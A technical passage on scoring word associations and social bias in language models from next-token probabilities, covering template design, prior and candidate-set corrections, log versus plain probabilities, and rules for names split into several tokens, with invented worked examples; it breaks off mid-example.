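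Henlein and Mehler's results for rooms suggest that priors account for part of the disagreement between the two directions. They compared model scores with how often objects appear in each room in a labelled collection of indoor videos, using a correlation measure that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.56 when predicting the room from the object and 0.32 when predicting the object from the room. When they divided each probability by its value after a neutral cue, the scores became 0.41 and 0.42. The same correction narrowed the gap in GPT-2, but in GPT-Neo the gap reversed with little change in size, from 0.44 against 0.34 to 0.35 against 0.44. Even when the correlations are equal, the individual scores may differ. It seems safest to treat the two directions as different tests and to report which one produced a score.

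### What a template needs

Every candidate should fit the template grammatically, because a model gives a low probability to a word that would make the sentence ungrammatical, whatever the word means. WEAT's lists make this difficult because most of their words are nouns, but five pleasant words (loyal, gentle, honest, lucky, happy) and two unpleasant ones (ugly, rotten) are adjectives. A template such as "Tulips are" would therefore bias the result toward the pleasant list. "Wasps are" would have a similar bias, so comparing flowers with insects would remove some of it, but the result would still depend mostly on seven words out of fifty. "These words are associated: tulip and" avoids this problem because any part of speech can come next in a list of words.

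Articles cause the same kind of problem, because a template that ends in "a" suits "gift" but not "accident" or "happy". In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) put the article in the candidate instead. After "The person who has testosterone is", they scored "a man" and "a woman" alongside words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary". Every candidate fits grammatically, but comparing "a woman" with "transgender" also reflects how often people put a noun rather than an adjective after "is". In a second test, they used the gender terms as cues and 110 illnesses as candidates.

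Hafner and colleagues also scored 47 unrelated nouns as a baseline for the first test. Some of the 16 models consistently linked these nouns with sex characteristics more strongly than they did words such as "nonbinary". Such a baseline takes little extra work and shows when a candidate's probability is too low to mean much.

The template should also add little meaning of its own. Hodel and colleagues adapted another group's prompt for eliciting antonyms, which told the model that two words were antonyms and gave the first. They changed "antonyms" to "associated" and tested variations of the prompt on GPT-2. They judged the variations by how well the scores matched human ratings of word similarity and pleasantness, and by the effect sizes on the WEAT word lists. Because they later used the same kinds of data to validate the method, some of GPT-2's agreement with people comes from this selection.

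They settled on two templates. For single words, they use "These words are associated: [TARGET] and". For phrases and whole sentences, such as lines from film reviews, they use 'This sentence and this word are associated: "This is [TARGET]" and "', which ends with an opening quotation mark.

A neutral template may still need to rule out the wrong kind of word. Drechsel and Herbold began their sentences with "My friend, [NAME]," because a sentence that starts with the gap could just as well begin with "He" or "She". The version for decoder-only models uses the words "has the first name" for the same purpose.

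The space before a candidate is easy to get wrong. In GPT-2 and many later models, a token can include the space in front of it, so "love" with and without a leading space are different tokens with different probabilities. After "tulip and", the version with the space is correct. If the template itself ends in a space, that version no longer fits, and the model has to continue from a sequence that was rare in its training text. After the opening quotation mark in RPAM's second template, the version without the space is correct, but it may be split into several tokens even if the version with the space is a single token. Drechsel and Herbold dealt with this by summing the probabilities of all the single-token versions of a name, with or without the space and in any capitalisation.

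Finally, the format has to suit the model. A base model, which is trained only to continue text, can take the template as it stands. A chat-tuned model is trained further to answer users, and it may respond to an unfinished sentence by commenting on it. Drechsel and Herbold therefore gave the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.2 the original sentence with its [NAME] placeholder and an instruction to return only the most likely first name, then used the probabilities of the answer's first token. The instruction discourages commentary, but the score then reflects how the model follows instructions as well as what it would write unprompted. Hodel and colleagues used their two templates for both the base and chat-tuned versions of Mistral 7B.

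### Models that open with filler

Even with a good template, a model may begin with words such as "I think" before it gets to an association. The first position then gives every candidate a low probability. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, responded by looking at several positions. Their template reads "When 'red' is mentioned, people often associate it with the following words:", with the cue in place of "red". They let the model write a few tokens (their settings list five) and record each candidate's probability at every position. For a single-token candidate a, the score is the highest of these:

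$$P(a) = \max_{0 \le m < k} \; p(\hat{y}_m = a)$$

Here k is the number of positions in the window and ŷ_m is the token at position m, counting from zero. For instance, if the model writes "I think of", "blood" might have a probability of 0.001 at the start and 0.2 at the fourth position, and its score would be 0.2.

The window solves the filler problem but creates others. At the fourth position, the model is continuing its own words as well as the template. If it has written "love and", a high probability for "peace" may come from "love" rather than from the cue. If the program chooses tokens at random, the filler and the scores can change from run to run. The maxima also no longer form a probability distribution, because three candidates could each reach 0.5 at different positions, for a total of 1.5. For a small set of candidates, it may be cleaner to end the template with "I think of"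 for every cue and score the candidates at the first position.

### Access to the probabilities

The procedure requires the probability of every candidate, even unlikely ones. Anyone who can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read the whole distribution. Companies that run models for their customers may return only part of the distribution or none of it.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not return log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) or let users switch off its reasoning. The second restriction would be a problem even if the model returned log probabilities, because a model that reasons before it answers computes the answer's probabilities from its reasoning as well as from the template.

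In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting log probabilities from four earlier models, GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex and 5.4. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off. These log probabilities were for the token the model had chosen, but an association test also needs those of the alternatives. Requests for two or more alternatives at each position worked on GPT-5.1 but at first caused errors on the other three. One user later got a request for 20 to work on GPT-5.4. Companies that host open-weight models may also return log probabilities for alternatives. LangChain, which makes software for connecting programs to language models, documents a setting for one such host, Fireworks, that controls how many of the top log probabilities are returned for each token.

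Even 20 alternatives are too few for most association tests. "Caress" and "diploma" are on WEAT's pleasant list, but they are unlikely to be among the 20 most probable tokens after "tulip and". The researcher would then know only that they are less probable than the twentieth token. For closed models, Hodel and colleagues suggest training an open model to imitate the closed one and testing the copy, but they did not check whether a copy keeps the original's associations.

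## Correcting for how common each word is

A common word is a fairly likely continuation of almost any prompt. After "These words are associated: tulip and", a model will probably give "love" a much higher probability than "caress", and the same is probably true after "wasp and". Both words are on WEAT's pleasant list, but "love" appears far more often in text, which explains most of the gap. Researchers correct for this by either dividing each probability by a prior or rescaling the candidates' probabilities to sum to one. Whether either correction changes the result depends on whether the test averages probabilities or their logarithms, a choice that gets less attention.

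### How much frequency matters

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the log probabilities that models of up to 12 billion parameters give to words in ordinary sentences. They used three predictors: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability (roughly, how often it follows the four words before it), and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variance early in training, when frequency had its strongest effect, and still explained at least half at the end of training. Even late in training, the models gave frequent words more probability than 5-gram probability alone would predict, although frequency had less weight in larger models.

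Word frequency can affect a model's probabilities much less when the prompt is most of a sentence. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each completed by at least 100 people. Across the words people supplied, the rank correlation between the models' probabilities and word frequency was only 0.187. For the bee sentence, the five most likely continuations in a model with 160 million parameters included "new", a common word that fits almost anywhere, but the top five in a model with 2.8 billion parameters did not.

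That low correlation probably understates the problem for association tests. It was measured on sentences that narrow the choice of next word, and it covers only words that somebody thought would fit. A deliberately bland template narrows the choice much less, and WEAT's lists contain many words that nobody would suggest after "tulip and".

### Dividing by a prior

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, introduced the best-known correction. They designed it for BERT, the fill-in-the-blank model. To measure how strongly BERT links "he" with "programmer", they look up the probability of "he" in the blank of "___ is a programmer". Then they blank out "programmer" as well and look up "he" in the first blank of "___ is a ___". The second probability is the prior, which shows how much BERT favours "he" in this sentence when it knows nothing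 about the job. The association is

$$\text{assoc}(\text{he}, \text{programmer}) = \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

A positive value means "programmer" makes "he" more likely. Kurita and colleagues subtract the same quantity for "she" and call the result the log probability bias score.

Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.30 with "programmer" and 0.20 without it, and gives "she" 0.06 with it and 0.10 without it (the numbers are invented). The association is log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for "he" and log(0.06/0.10) = −0.51 for "she", so the bias score, which is the difference between them, is 0.92. Without dividing by the priors, the score would be log(0.30/0.06) = 1.61. This is higher by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because "he" is twice as likely as "she" without "programmer".

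On five of the WEAT tests, Kurita and colleagues obtained effect sizes between 0.85 and 1.13, all significant at p < 0.01. Cosine similarity on the same model gave effect sizes between 0.50 and 1.00, none of them significant. These figures are not directly comparable. Many of WEAT's target words made the template ungrammatical, so the probability method used a few general words instead. For the test on European American and African American names, it used "black" and "white" in sentences about people rather than names. In *The BIAS Detection Framework*, Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024) also point out that the probability method's effect size is divided by the standard deviation over the attribute words, while WEAT uses the standard deviation over the target words. They suspect this was because there were so few target words.

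For a decoder-only model, the prior has to come from a second prompt that stops where the candidate would begin. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) does this for multiple-choice questions. It divides an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short, general phrase, which is usually the end of the same prompt ("because" for questions about causes).

Henlein and Mehler adapted the score of Kurita and colleagues more directly. They cut the sentence off before the word to predict, as in "A toothbrush is usually in the", and then replaced the object with a neutral equivalent to obtain the prior. For a candidate v and a cue t, the score is

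$$\text{assoc}(v,t) = \log \frac{P(v \mid \text{template with } t)}{P(v \mid \text{template with a neutral cue})}$$

This is an estimate of pointwise mutual information, with the neutral cue standing in for "in general".

Bayes' rule probably explains why this correction helped their models predict objects from rooms but hurt predictions of rooms from objects. The benchmark was P(room | object), the share of an object's appearances that fall in each room. When the object is the cue, the model's raw probability for a room already estimates that quantity, so dividing by the room's prior moves the score away from it. When the room is the cue, the raw probability estimates P(object | room). Dividing that by the object's prior gives P(room | object) divided by the room's prior, which is closer to the benchmark. On two other sets of word pairs, objects with their parts and actions with their objects,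 the correction changed the overall correlations by no more than 0.06. The corrected scores were also logarithms, while the raw ones apparently were not, so the prior may not account for all of the change.

A researcher should correct for a word's prior probability when measuring how much the cue changes that word's chances, but not when finding out what the model will probably write next.

### Rescaling over the candidates

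Hodel and colleagues use no prior in RPAM. For a candidate v in the candidate set C, their softmax over the candidates' logits gives the same number as taking the model's ordinary probabilities and dividing by their total over the set:

$$\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}} = \frac{e^{z_v} / \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c} / \sum_{j} e^{z_j}} = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{c \in C} p(c)}$$

Here j runs over the whole vocabulary. Its sum appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the middle fraction, so it cancels.

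This candidate-set normalisation removes differences between cues in how probable they make the candidate list as a whole. "Marriage", for example, might raise the probability of "love", "family" and "divorce" all at once, while a rare flower name might make another flower more likely instead. Normalisation doesn't change the candidates' probabilities relative to each other, so if "love" is 50 times as probable as "caress" after "tulip and", it is still 50 times as probable afterwards. Correcting for "love" being the more common word requires a prior, which differs from word to word.

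### What cancels in the effect size

On a logarithmic scale, both corrections turn out to make no difference to WEAT's effect size. Take the direction RPAM uses, with target words as cues and attribute words as candidates. The uncorrected association of a target word t is

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \log p(a \mid t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \log p(b \mid t)$$

Dividing each probability by its prior p₀ subtracts log p₀ from each logarithm. The association becomes s(t) − k, where

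$$k = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \log p_0(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \log p_0(b)$$

The constant k does not depend on t, so it shifts every target word's association by the same amount. The difference between the two groups' means and the standard deviation stay the same, so the effect size d does too. The p-value of the permutation test is also unchanged because the two groups have equal size.

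Normalisation subtracts log Z(t), where Z(t) is the candidates' total probability after the cue t. This term is subtracted from both the average over A and the average over B, so it cancels in s(t).

When attribute words are the cues and target words are the candidates, the two corrections swap roles. The prior correction now subtracts log p₀(t) from both averages, so it cancels within s(t). Normalisation now uses a total that depends on the attribute word, so it shifts every target word's association by the same constant and again leaves d unchanged.

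This holds for the prior only if every cue goes into the same template or set of templates. If some cues go into "The ___ is" and others into "___ are", a candidate has a different prior in each, so the constant is no longer the same for all words.

None of this holds for plain probabilities, where dividing by a prior changes how much each candidate counts and normalising multiplies each cue's row by a different factor. An invented example with two cues and two candidates shows the difference, with the prior in the last row.

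| Cue | love | filth |
|---|---|---|
| tulip | 0.40% | 0.01% |
| wasp | 0.60% | 0.06% |
| neutral cue | 0.50% | 0.02% |

"Love" is 40 times as likely as "filth" after "tulip", but only 10 times as likely after "wasp", so a sensible test should rate "tulip" as more pleasant than "wasp". When each attribute set contains one word, the association is the score for "love" minus the score for "filth".

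| Score | tulip | wasp | tulip minus wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability, uncorrected | 0.0039 | 0.0054 | −0.0015 |
| Plain probability, divided by prior | 0.30 | −1.80 | 2.10 |
| Plain probability, normalised | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.133 |
| Log probability, uncorrected | 3.69 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Log probability, divided by prior | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| Log probability, normalised | 3.69 | 2.30 | 1.39 |

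All three logarithmic scores give the same difference, 1.39, which is the logarithm of 40/10. The three plain scores all differ, and on the uncorrected one the wasp scores as more pleasant than the tulip, because "love" is so much more common than "filth" that a small rise in its probability after "wasp" outweighs a sixfold rise in the probability of "filth".

A common word can dominate a list's average even when the list is long. Suppose one pleasant word has a probability of 2% and the other 24 have 0.01% each. The common word accounts for 89% of the average, so the test mostly measures that word. Normalisation doesn't help, because it leaves the proportions unchanged. RPAM averages plain normalised probabilities, so a few common attribute words probably determine most of its result.

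Logarithms give each candidate equal weight, so a rise from one in a hundred million to one in ten million counts as much as a rise from 1% to 10%, even though the first would hardly ever affect what the model writes. Rare words also appear less often in the training text, so the model's probabilities for them may be less reliable. Averaging over 25 words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

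Data from people also suggest that normalisation matters little on this kind of scale. Jacobs and Grobol compared the log odds of the models' continuations with those of people's, first using the models' ordinary probabilities and then rescaling them over the words people had given. The slope was 0.244 before rescaling and 0.252 after.

### When the prior still matters

The cancellation also applies to the effect size that Kurita and colleagues used. If all the attribute words go through the same templates, the priors shift every attribute word's score by the same amount. This changes neither the difference between the attribute sets nor the standard deviation over the attribute words. In that case, the priors can't be why their method found significant associations where cosine similarity did not.

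The prior does matter when the result depends on whether a single score is above or below zero. Kurita and colleagues also measured the share of words that BERT linked more strongly with "he" than with "she". It was 88.5% for the job titles of the best-paid employees of one American county, 84.0% for technology skills, 80.0% for positive character traits and 78.9% for negative ones.

The last two figures are hard to interpret as stereotypes about particular traits, since BERT linked good and bad qualities with "he" to almost the same degree. A prior that was slightly too low for "he", or too high for "she", would raise all of these percentages. A different neutral sentence might have changed the percentages considerably without changing the effect sizes.

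Correcting for the prior also matters when ranking candidates after a single cue, for example to find the words a model links most strongly with "nurse". Without the correction, common words tend to fill the top of the list.

### RPAM with and without normalisation

Hodel and colleagues tested what normalisation contributes by removing it. They gave GPT-2 each of 399 words as a cue, and scored the word by the average probability of WEAT's pleasant words minus that of the unpleasant words. Students had already rated the 399 words for pleasantness in a study by the psychologist Francis Bellezza and his colleagues. The table gives the correlation between the scores and the students' ratings.

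| Template | Normalised | Not normalised |
|---|---|---|
| For single words ("These words are associated: …") | 0.79 | −0.37 |
| For phrases ("This sentence and this word are associated: …") | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The difference may be so large because a word's uncorrected association is its normalised association multiplied by Z(t), the total probability of the candidates after that word. If Z(t) varies widely, it can affect the result more than pleasantness does. In the tulip example, the total is 0.41% after "tulip" and 0.66% after "wasp", which was enough to reverse the order. A negative correlation like −0.37 could arise if pleasant candidates dominate the average after most cues and the total happens to be higher after unpleasant words. Pearson's correlation, used here, is also sensitive to a few very large values, which raw probabilities easily produce.

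Hodel and colleagues describe the version without normalisation as "akin to" the metric of Kurita and colleagues. The resemblance is loose, because Kurita and colleagues' metric divides by a prior and takes a logarithm, and the version without normalisation does neither. The poor results in the right-hand column are therefore not evidence against Kurita and colleagues' metric.

The ablation shows that averages of raw probabilities should not be compared across cues, but it does not show that association scores need normalising in general. With log probabilities, normalisation would change neither the words' associations nor their correlation with the ratings. It would be more informative to compare RPAM's normalised probabilities with plain averages of log probabilities, which need no correction, but the ablation does not settle how the two compare.

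### Choosing the neutral cue

Where the prior does affect the result, its source can matter a great deal. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using mGPT, a multilingual decoder-only model. It takes the model's probabilities for "salt" and "coriander" after the prompt "The soup was seasoned with" and compares them with two priors. The first is the word's frequency in ordinary text collections, and the second is its frequency in mGPT's own output, estimated by sampling text from the model. The last two rows are base-2 logarithms, so each extra point means a doubling.

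| | salt | coriander |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the prompt | 13% | 0.26% |
| Log ratio to frequency in text collections | 11.66 | 11.52 |
| Log ratio to frequency in the model's output | 16.67 | 22.94 |

"Salt" has about 49 times the raw probability of "coriander". The prompt favours the two words almost equally when measured against the first prior, but against the second it raises the probability of "coriander" about 77 times as much as that of "salt".

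Hopton and colleagues, who study reading times, argue that both probabilities should come from the same model. That seems right for a bias test too, since it measures how much a cue changes the model's predictions. But their estimate for "coriander" is about three in ten billion, and a small absolute error in a number that small greatly changes the ratio. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026), which uses counts of expressions in generated text, similarly warns that pointwise mutual information is less stable for rare events, and groups rare expressions with others of similar meaning before computing it.

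Most researchers use a neutral prompt instead of sampling large amounts of text, but a model can strongly favor one word even after a prompt that looks neutral. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gives "apple" a probability of more than 90% after generic requests such as "Name a word". After "Name a fruit", the probability was 1.6%. Someone who used the probability after the generic request as the prior would get log(0.016/0.9), or about −4, and conclude that the word "fruit" makes this model much less likely to say "apple".

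Placeholders such as "N/A" can also mislead. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that a model judging whether a sentence follows from a question leaned towards "entailment" when both were replaced with "N/A", apparently because the two texts were identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that replacing "N/A" with one random English word improved GPT-J's overall performance, and that random words from the task's subject area improved it further.

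Such a correction can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, corrected the answers of Llama 3.1 8B with a prior averaged over the inputs "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. Accuracy on yes–no arithmetic questions rose from 74.2% to 86.0%, but accuracy on multiple-choice social science questions fell from 69.7% to 55.7%. Two methods that took the prior from real questions left the social science score almost unchanged and did slightly better on arithmetic.

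Bhatt and Ivanova's own method subtracts each answer's average log probability over a sample of questions. They also tested whether a correction computed for one model or prompt format works for another. It kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of transfers between models and about 10% of transfers between prompt formats. They tested question answering with a few fixed answers, so these figures may not apply to word associations, but they are a good reason to compute a new prior for every model and template.

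For an association test, the equivalent of using real questions is to average a candidate's probability over many ordinary cues:

$$p_0(v) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} P(v \mid t)$$

where T is the set of cues. No single cue then has to be neutral. *PromptNCE* (2026) defines the prior in a similar way, as the chance that people say a word first, averaged over all possible cue words. It asks a language model to estimate the number directly, with the guidance that very common responses such as "water" and "love" lie between 0.001 and 0.01 and most words between 0.00001 and 0.0001.

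The average still depends on which cues it includes. If half of them are flowers, "garden" will have a high prior and will look only weakly related to any one flower. Using a broad set of cues from outside the test avoids this but requires more runs of the model.

### Choosing the candidates

Normalisation needs no neutral cue, but it makes every score depend on the other words in the list. Suppose a researcher adds "sting" to the unpleasant words in the earlier example, and the model gives it a probability of 2% after "wasp" and 0.01% after "tulip". The normalised probability of "love" after "wasp" drops from 0.91 to 0.23, although the model still gives "love" a probability of 0.60%. After "tulip", the normalised probability of "love" drops only from 0.98 to 0.95. The difference between the two cues' associations grows from 0.13 to 1.09.

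Part of that growth is legitimate, because the model links "sting", an unpleasant word, with wasps. But wasps also literally sting, and this single connection now dominates the test by raising the unpleasant average and shrinking the share left for "love". With log probabilities, "sting" would affect the unpleasant average but not the score for "love".

A word's normalised probabilities from different tests are not comparable. "Family" is in both WEAT's long list of pleasant words and its short list of family words. The test with the long list has 49 other candidate words and the test with the short list has 15, so the normalised probability of "family" after the same name will usually be higher in the second test, even with the same prompt and model.

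## Scoring names that take several tokens

A single lookup can score a candidate only if the tokeniser stores it as one token. When the tokeniser splits a name, researchers combine the probabilities of its pieces in several ways, and the method they choose can change which of two names scores higher.

### The joint probability

The chain rule of probability says how to combine the pieces. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. For a name with tokens s₁ to sₙ after a prompt c, this gives the joint probability:

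$$P(\text{name} \mid c) = p(s_1 \mid c)\; p(s_2 \mid c, s_1) \cdots p(s_n \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1})$$

Every factor is an ordinary next-token probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\text{name} \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Hafner and colleagues score their gender terms and illnesses this way. Their example is "nonbinary", which a tokeniser might split into "non", "bi" and "nary". To score it after "The person who has testosterone is", a program does the following:

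1. Append the three pieces to the prompt and run the model once on the whole sequence. A decoder-only model computes a next-token distribution at every position, using only the tokens up to that position.
2. At "is", look up the log probability of "non".
3. At "non", look up "bi", and at "bi", look up "nary".
4. Add the three numbers.

Each token's score is read from the position before it, which is easy to get wrong. The method also takes more computation than scoring single tokens, because each run covers only one candidate. With 50 cues and 32 split names, it takes 1,600 runs instead of 50, although a program can save the computation for each prompt and reuse it, so that each run processes only the name's few tokens.

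The joint probability is the chance that the model generates exactly these tokens next when sampling from its own distribution. This makes it the natural choice for predicting what the model will write, but it depends on the tokeniser. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser split it, and measure how far real models depart from this.

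One study estimated the effect of splitting a string into two tokens by comparing strings on either side of a tokeniser's vocabulary cutoff. Common tokenisers add tokens one at a time in ranked order and stop at a fixed number, such as 32,000. Strings just before and just after the cutoff are much alike, but the tokeniser stores those before it whole and splits those after it in two. A jump in probability at the cutoff therefore estimates the effect of splitting. In models with 850 million parameters, a string got about 2.7 times as much probability when it was a single token. In models with under 100 million parameters, the factor reached 17. These are averages over many strings and contexts, so the factor for a particular name could be quite different.

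### Other rules in use

The simplest alternative is to leave out names that the tokeniser splits, as Drechsel and Herbold did for their gender scores. The remaining scores are sound, but the test then covers only single-token names, which may exclude more names from one group than from the other.

A second option is to score only the first token. Drechsel and Herbold used a version of this for terms about race and religion. They noted that a first token can be one or two letters long and give little information about the word, so they counted it only if it made up at least half of the term's characters. Even then, the score includes the probability of every other word that begins with the same token, and two names with the same first token always get the same score.

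They also trained their method for altering models on the first token alone, which they acknowledge works only if that token carries most of the meaning. Part of the method learns a number that should be near +1 for one group and −1 for the other. In Llama 3.2, the correlation between this number and the correct label was 0.99 for gender, where the targets were "he" and "she", but 0.79 to 0.90 for pairs of races and religions. Drechsel and Herbold think that terms split into several tokens are the likely reason. In GPT-2, where most of the terms were single tokens, the correlations for race and religion were 0.98 or higher.

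For RPAM, Hodel and colleagues normalise the first token's probability over the candidate set and multiply it by the average probability of the remaining tokens. For a two-token word, only one token remains, so the score equals the joint probability apart from the normalisation. For longer words the score is higher, because the average of several probabilities is at least as large as their product. Hodel and colleagues credit the rule to Kurita and colleagues, but the main text of Kurita and colleagues' paper doesn't describe a rule for split words. The cosine baseline in that paper leaves out target words that are missing from BERT's vocabulary. The rule can't have had much effect on RPAM's published WEAT results for GPT-2, because GPT-2 splits few of the attribute words.

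Dai and colleagues take the plain average of the pieces' probabilities. For a candidate a with t tokens a⁰ to aᵗ⁻¹ and a window of k positions, the full version of their formula is

$$P(a) = \max_{0 \le m \le k-t} \; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=0}^{t-1} p(\hat{y}_{m+j} = a^{j})$$

The last rule, the per-token average, divides the sum of log probabilities by the number of tokens, n. This length normalisation is meant to stop long names from scoring low merely because their joint probability has more factors below one. Exponentiating the average gives the nth root of the joint probability.

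### One example under every rule

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities after some prompt. The numbers and the splits are invented.

- "Paul" is one token with a probability of 0.004.
- "Thorsten" is two tokens, "Thor" at 0.0005 and then "sten" at 0.4.
- "Gwendolyn" is three tokens, "Gwen" at 0.001, then "do" at 0.1 and "lyn" at 0.9.

The joint probability of "Thorsten" is 0.0005 × 0.4 = 0.0002, and that of "Gwendolyn" is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00009. Under RPAM's rule, the probabilities of the three first tokens add up to 0.0055, so the normalised first-token probability of "Gwendolyn" is 0.001/0.0055 = 0.182. Multiplying this by the average probability of the remaining two tokens, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.091.

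| Rule | Paul | Thorsten | Gwendolyn | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.00009 | Paul, Thorsten, Gwendolyn |
| First token only | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | Paul, Gwendolyn, Thorsten |
| Single-token names only | 0.004 | left out | left out | Paul |
| First token (normalised) × average of the rest | 0.727 | 0.036 | 0.091 | Paul, Gwendolyn, Thorsten |
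| Plain average of probabilities | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.334 | Gwendolyn, Thorsten, Paul |
| Average log probability per token | −5.52 | −4.26 | −3.11 | Gwendolyn, Thorsten, Paul |

The last two rules reverse the order of the names. The model is 44 times as likely to write "Paul" as "Gwendolyn", yet the plain average for "Gwendolyn" is 83 times that for "Paul". This happens because hardly anything but "lyn" can follow "Gwendo", so the final token has a high probability. That raises both averages, even though it has nothing to do with the prompt.

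A worse problem for an association test is that the plain average hardly depends on the cue, which is the only thing the test varies. If a different cue made "Gwen" ten times as likely, the joint probability of "Gwendolyn" would also rise tenfold, but its plain average would rise only from 0.334 to 0.337.

These figures assume that each token's probability is calculated with the name's earlier tokens already in the context. The formula of Dai and colleagues doesn't state this condition. If the program instead reads the probabilities while the model generates its own text, the model may write something other than "Gwen" first, which would make "do" and "lyn" very unlikely. The average would then be roughly a third of the first token's probability, so the rule would penalise long names instead of favouring them.

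A smaller flaw in RPAM's rule is that it normalises only the first tokens' probabilities, so the three scores in the table add up to 0.85. Normalising the joint probabilities instead would make the scores add up to one.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

The per-token average is a common choice. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested it against the plain sum on grammar, using models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs after subjects such as "The athlete near the bikes". For some verbs, the singular ("admires") took two tokens and the plural ("admire") took one.

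With the sum, the models first favoured the one-token plural and later learned to choose the correct form more often. Token count probably doesn't fully explain the early preference, because the plural forms are also more common; "admire" occurs about nine times as often as "admires" in the training text. With the per-token average, the two-token singular always scored higher after the early stages of training, so even a plural subject would get "admires". Michaelov and Arnett concluded that this normalisation was too strong.

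Researchers running an association test have a further reason to avoid it. In another invented example, two names are each twice as likely after cue A as after cue B, and one of them has two tokens.

| | One-token name | Two-token name |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability after cue A | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Joint probability after cue B | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Difference in log joint probability | 0.69 | 0.69 |
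| Difference in log probability per token | 0.69 | 0.35 |

The two names have the same association with cue A, and the joint probability gives both of them 0.69, the logarithm of 2. Dividing by the number of tokens halves the figure for the two-token name. In general, for a name with n tokens,

$$\frac{\log P(\text{name} \mid A)}{n} - \frac{\log P(\text{name} \mid B)}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{P(\text{name} \mid A)}{P(\text{name} \mid B)}$$

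If all the names have the same number of tokens, this factor cancels in the effect size d. If they don't, it can produce a bias even when the groups don't differ. Suppose every name in group X has one token, every name in group Y has two, and all of them are twice as likely after pleasant cues as after unpleasant ones. Per-token scoring gives every X name 0.69 and every Y name 0.35, so d reaches its maximum of 2.

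The joint probability needs no such adjustment when a test compares the same name across cues. "Thorsten" has an extra factor below one after every cue, and to the extent that this factor stays the same, it cancels in the difference between two log probabilities, as a prior does. The penalty that Lesci and colleagues measured also cancels if it is about equal after every cue, but their averages don't show whether it is.

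Length is harder to handle when ranking different names after a single cue. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this for classification, where a model chooses among answer labels of different lengths. Correcting each label's joint probability for its prior, without normalising for length, overcorrected and favoured longer labels. In one comparison, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.635 with this correction, 0.135 with length normalisation and 0.133 with both. The overcorrection may occur because a long label's prior is a product of several small numbers, so errors in those numbers can compound.

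Earlier work on classification mostly avoided the problem by replacing long labels with single-token synonyms, but a name such as "Gwendolyn" has no synonym. Researchers can instead compare long candidates with other long candidates. Hafner and colleagues used a baseline of 47 unrelated nouns with 9 to 13 letters, about the same length as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". Matching by number of tokens would be more exact, but researchers would have to redo the match for each tokeniser.

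### Where the name ends

Joint probability also has an error in models whose tokens include the space before a word, because only the next token shows whether the word has ended. If the tokeniser splits "Annette" into "Ann" and "ette", the probability of the token "Ann" covers both "Ann" and "Annette".

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that word probabilities can add up to more than one when they are calculated in the usual way, by multiplying the probabilities of each word's tokens. Their proof uses an extreme case in which a model is certain that the next token is "mat" and that "ron" comes after it. "Mat" then gets a probability of 1 and "matron" gets 1 × 1 = 1, so two words that can't both come next have a total probability of 2.

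This also means that "matron" can never score higher than "mat", even after "I was a", where "matron" makes far more sense. Likewise, "Annette" could never score higher than "Ann" after any cue.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction independently. Let B be the set of tokens that can begin a new word, together with the marker for the end of the text. For a name with the token sequence s, the corrected probability is

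$$P(\text{name} \mid c) = p(s \mid c) \times \frac{\sum_{b \in B} p(b \mid c, s)}{\sum_{b \in B} p(b \mid c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the name ends after its last token. The denominator is the probability that the prompt's last word has ended, which the calculation assumes.

The next example uses invented probabilities to show what can go wrong without the correction. It compares a prompt about a friend's first name with one about a friend from Paris. To keep the arithmetic short, we set the denominator to 1 and assume "Annette" always ends after "ette".

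| | Friend | Friend from Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "Ann" | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Probability that the name then ends | 0.70 | 0.20 |
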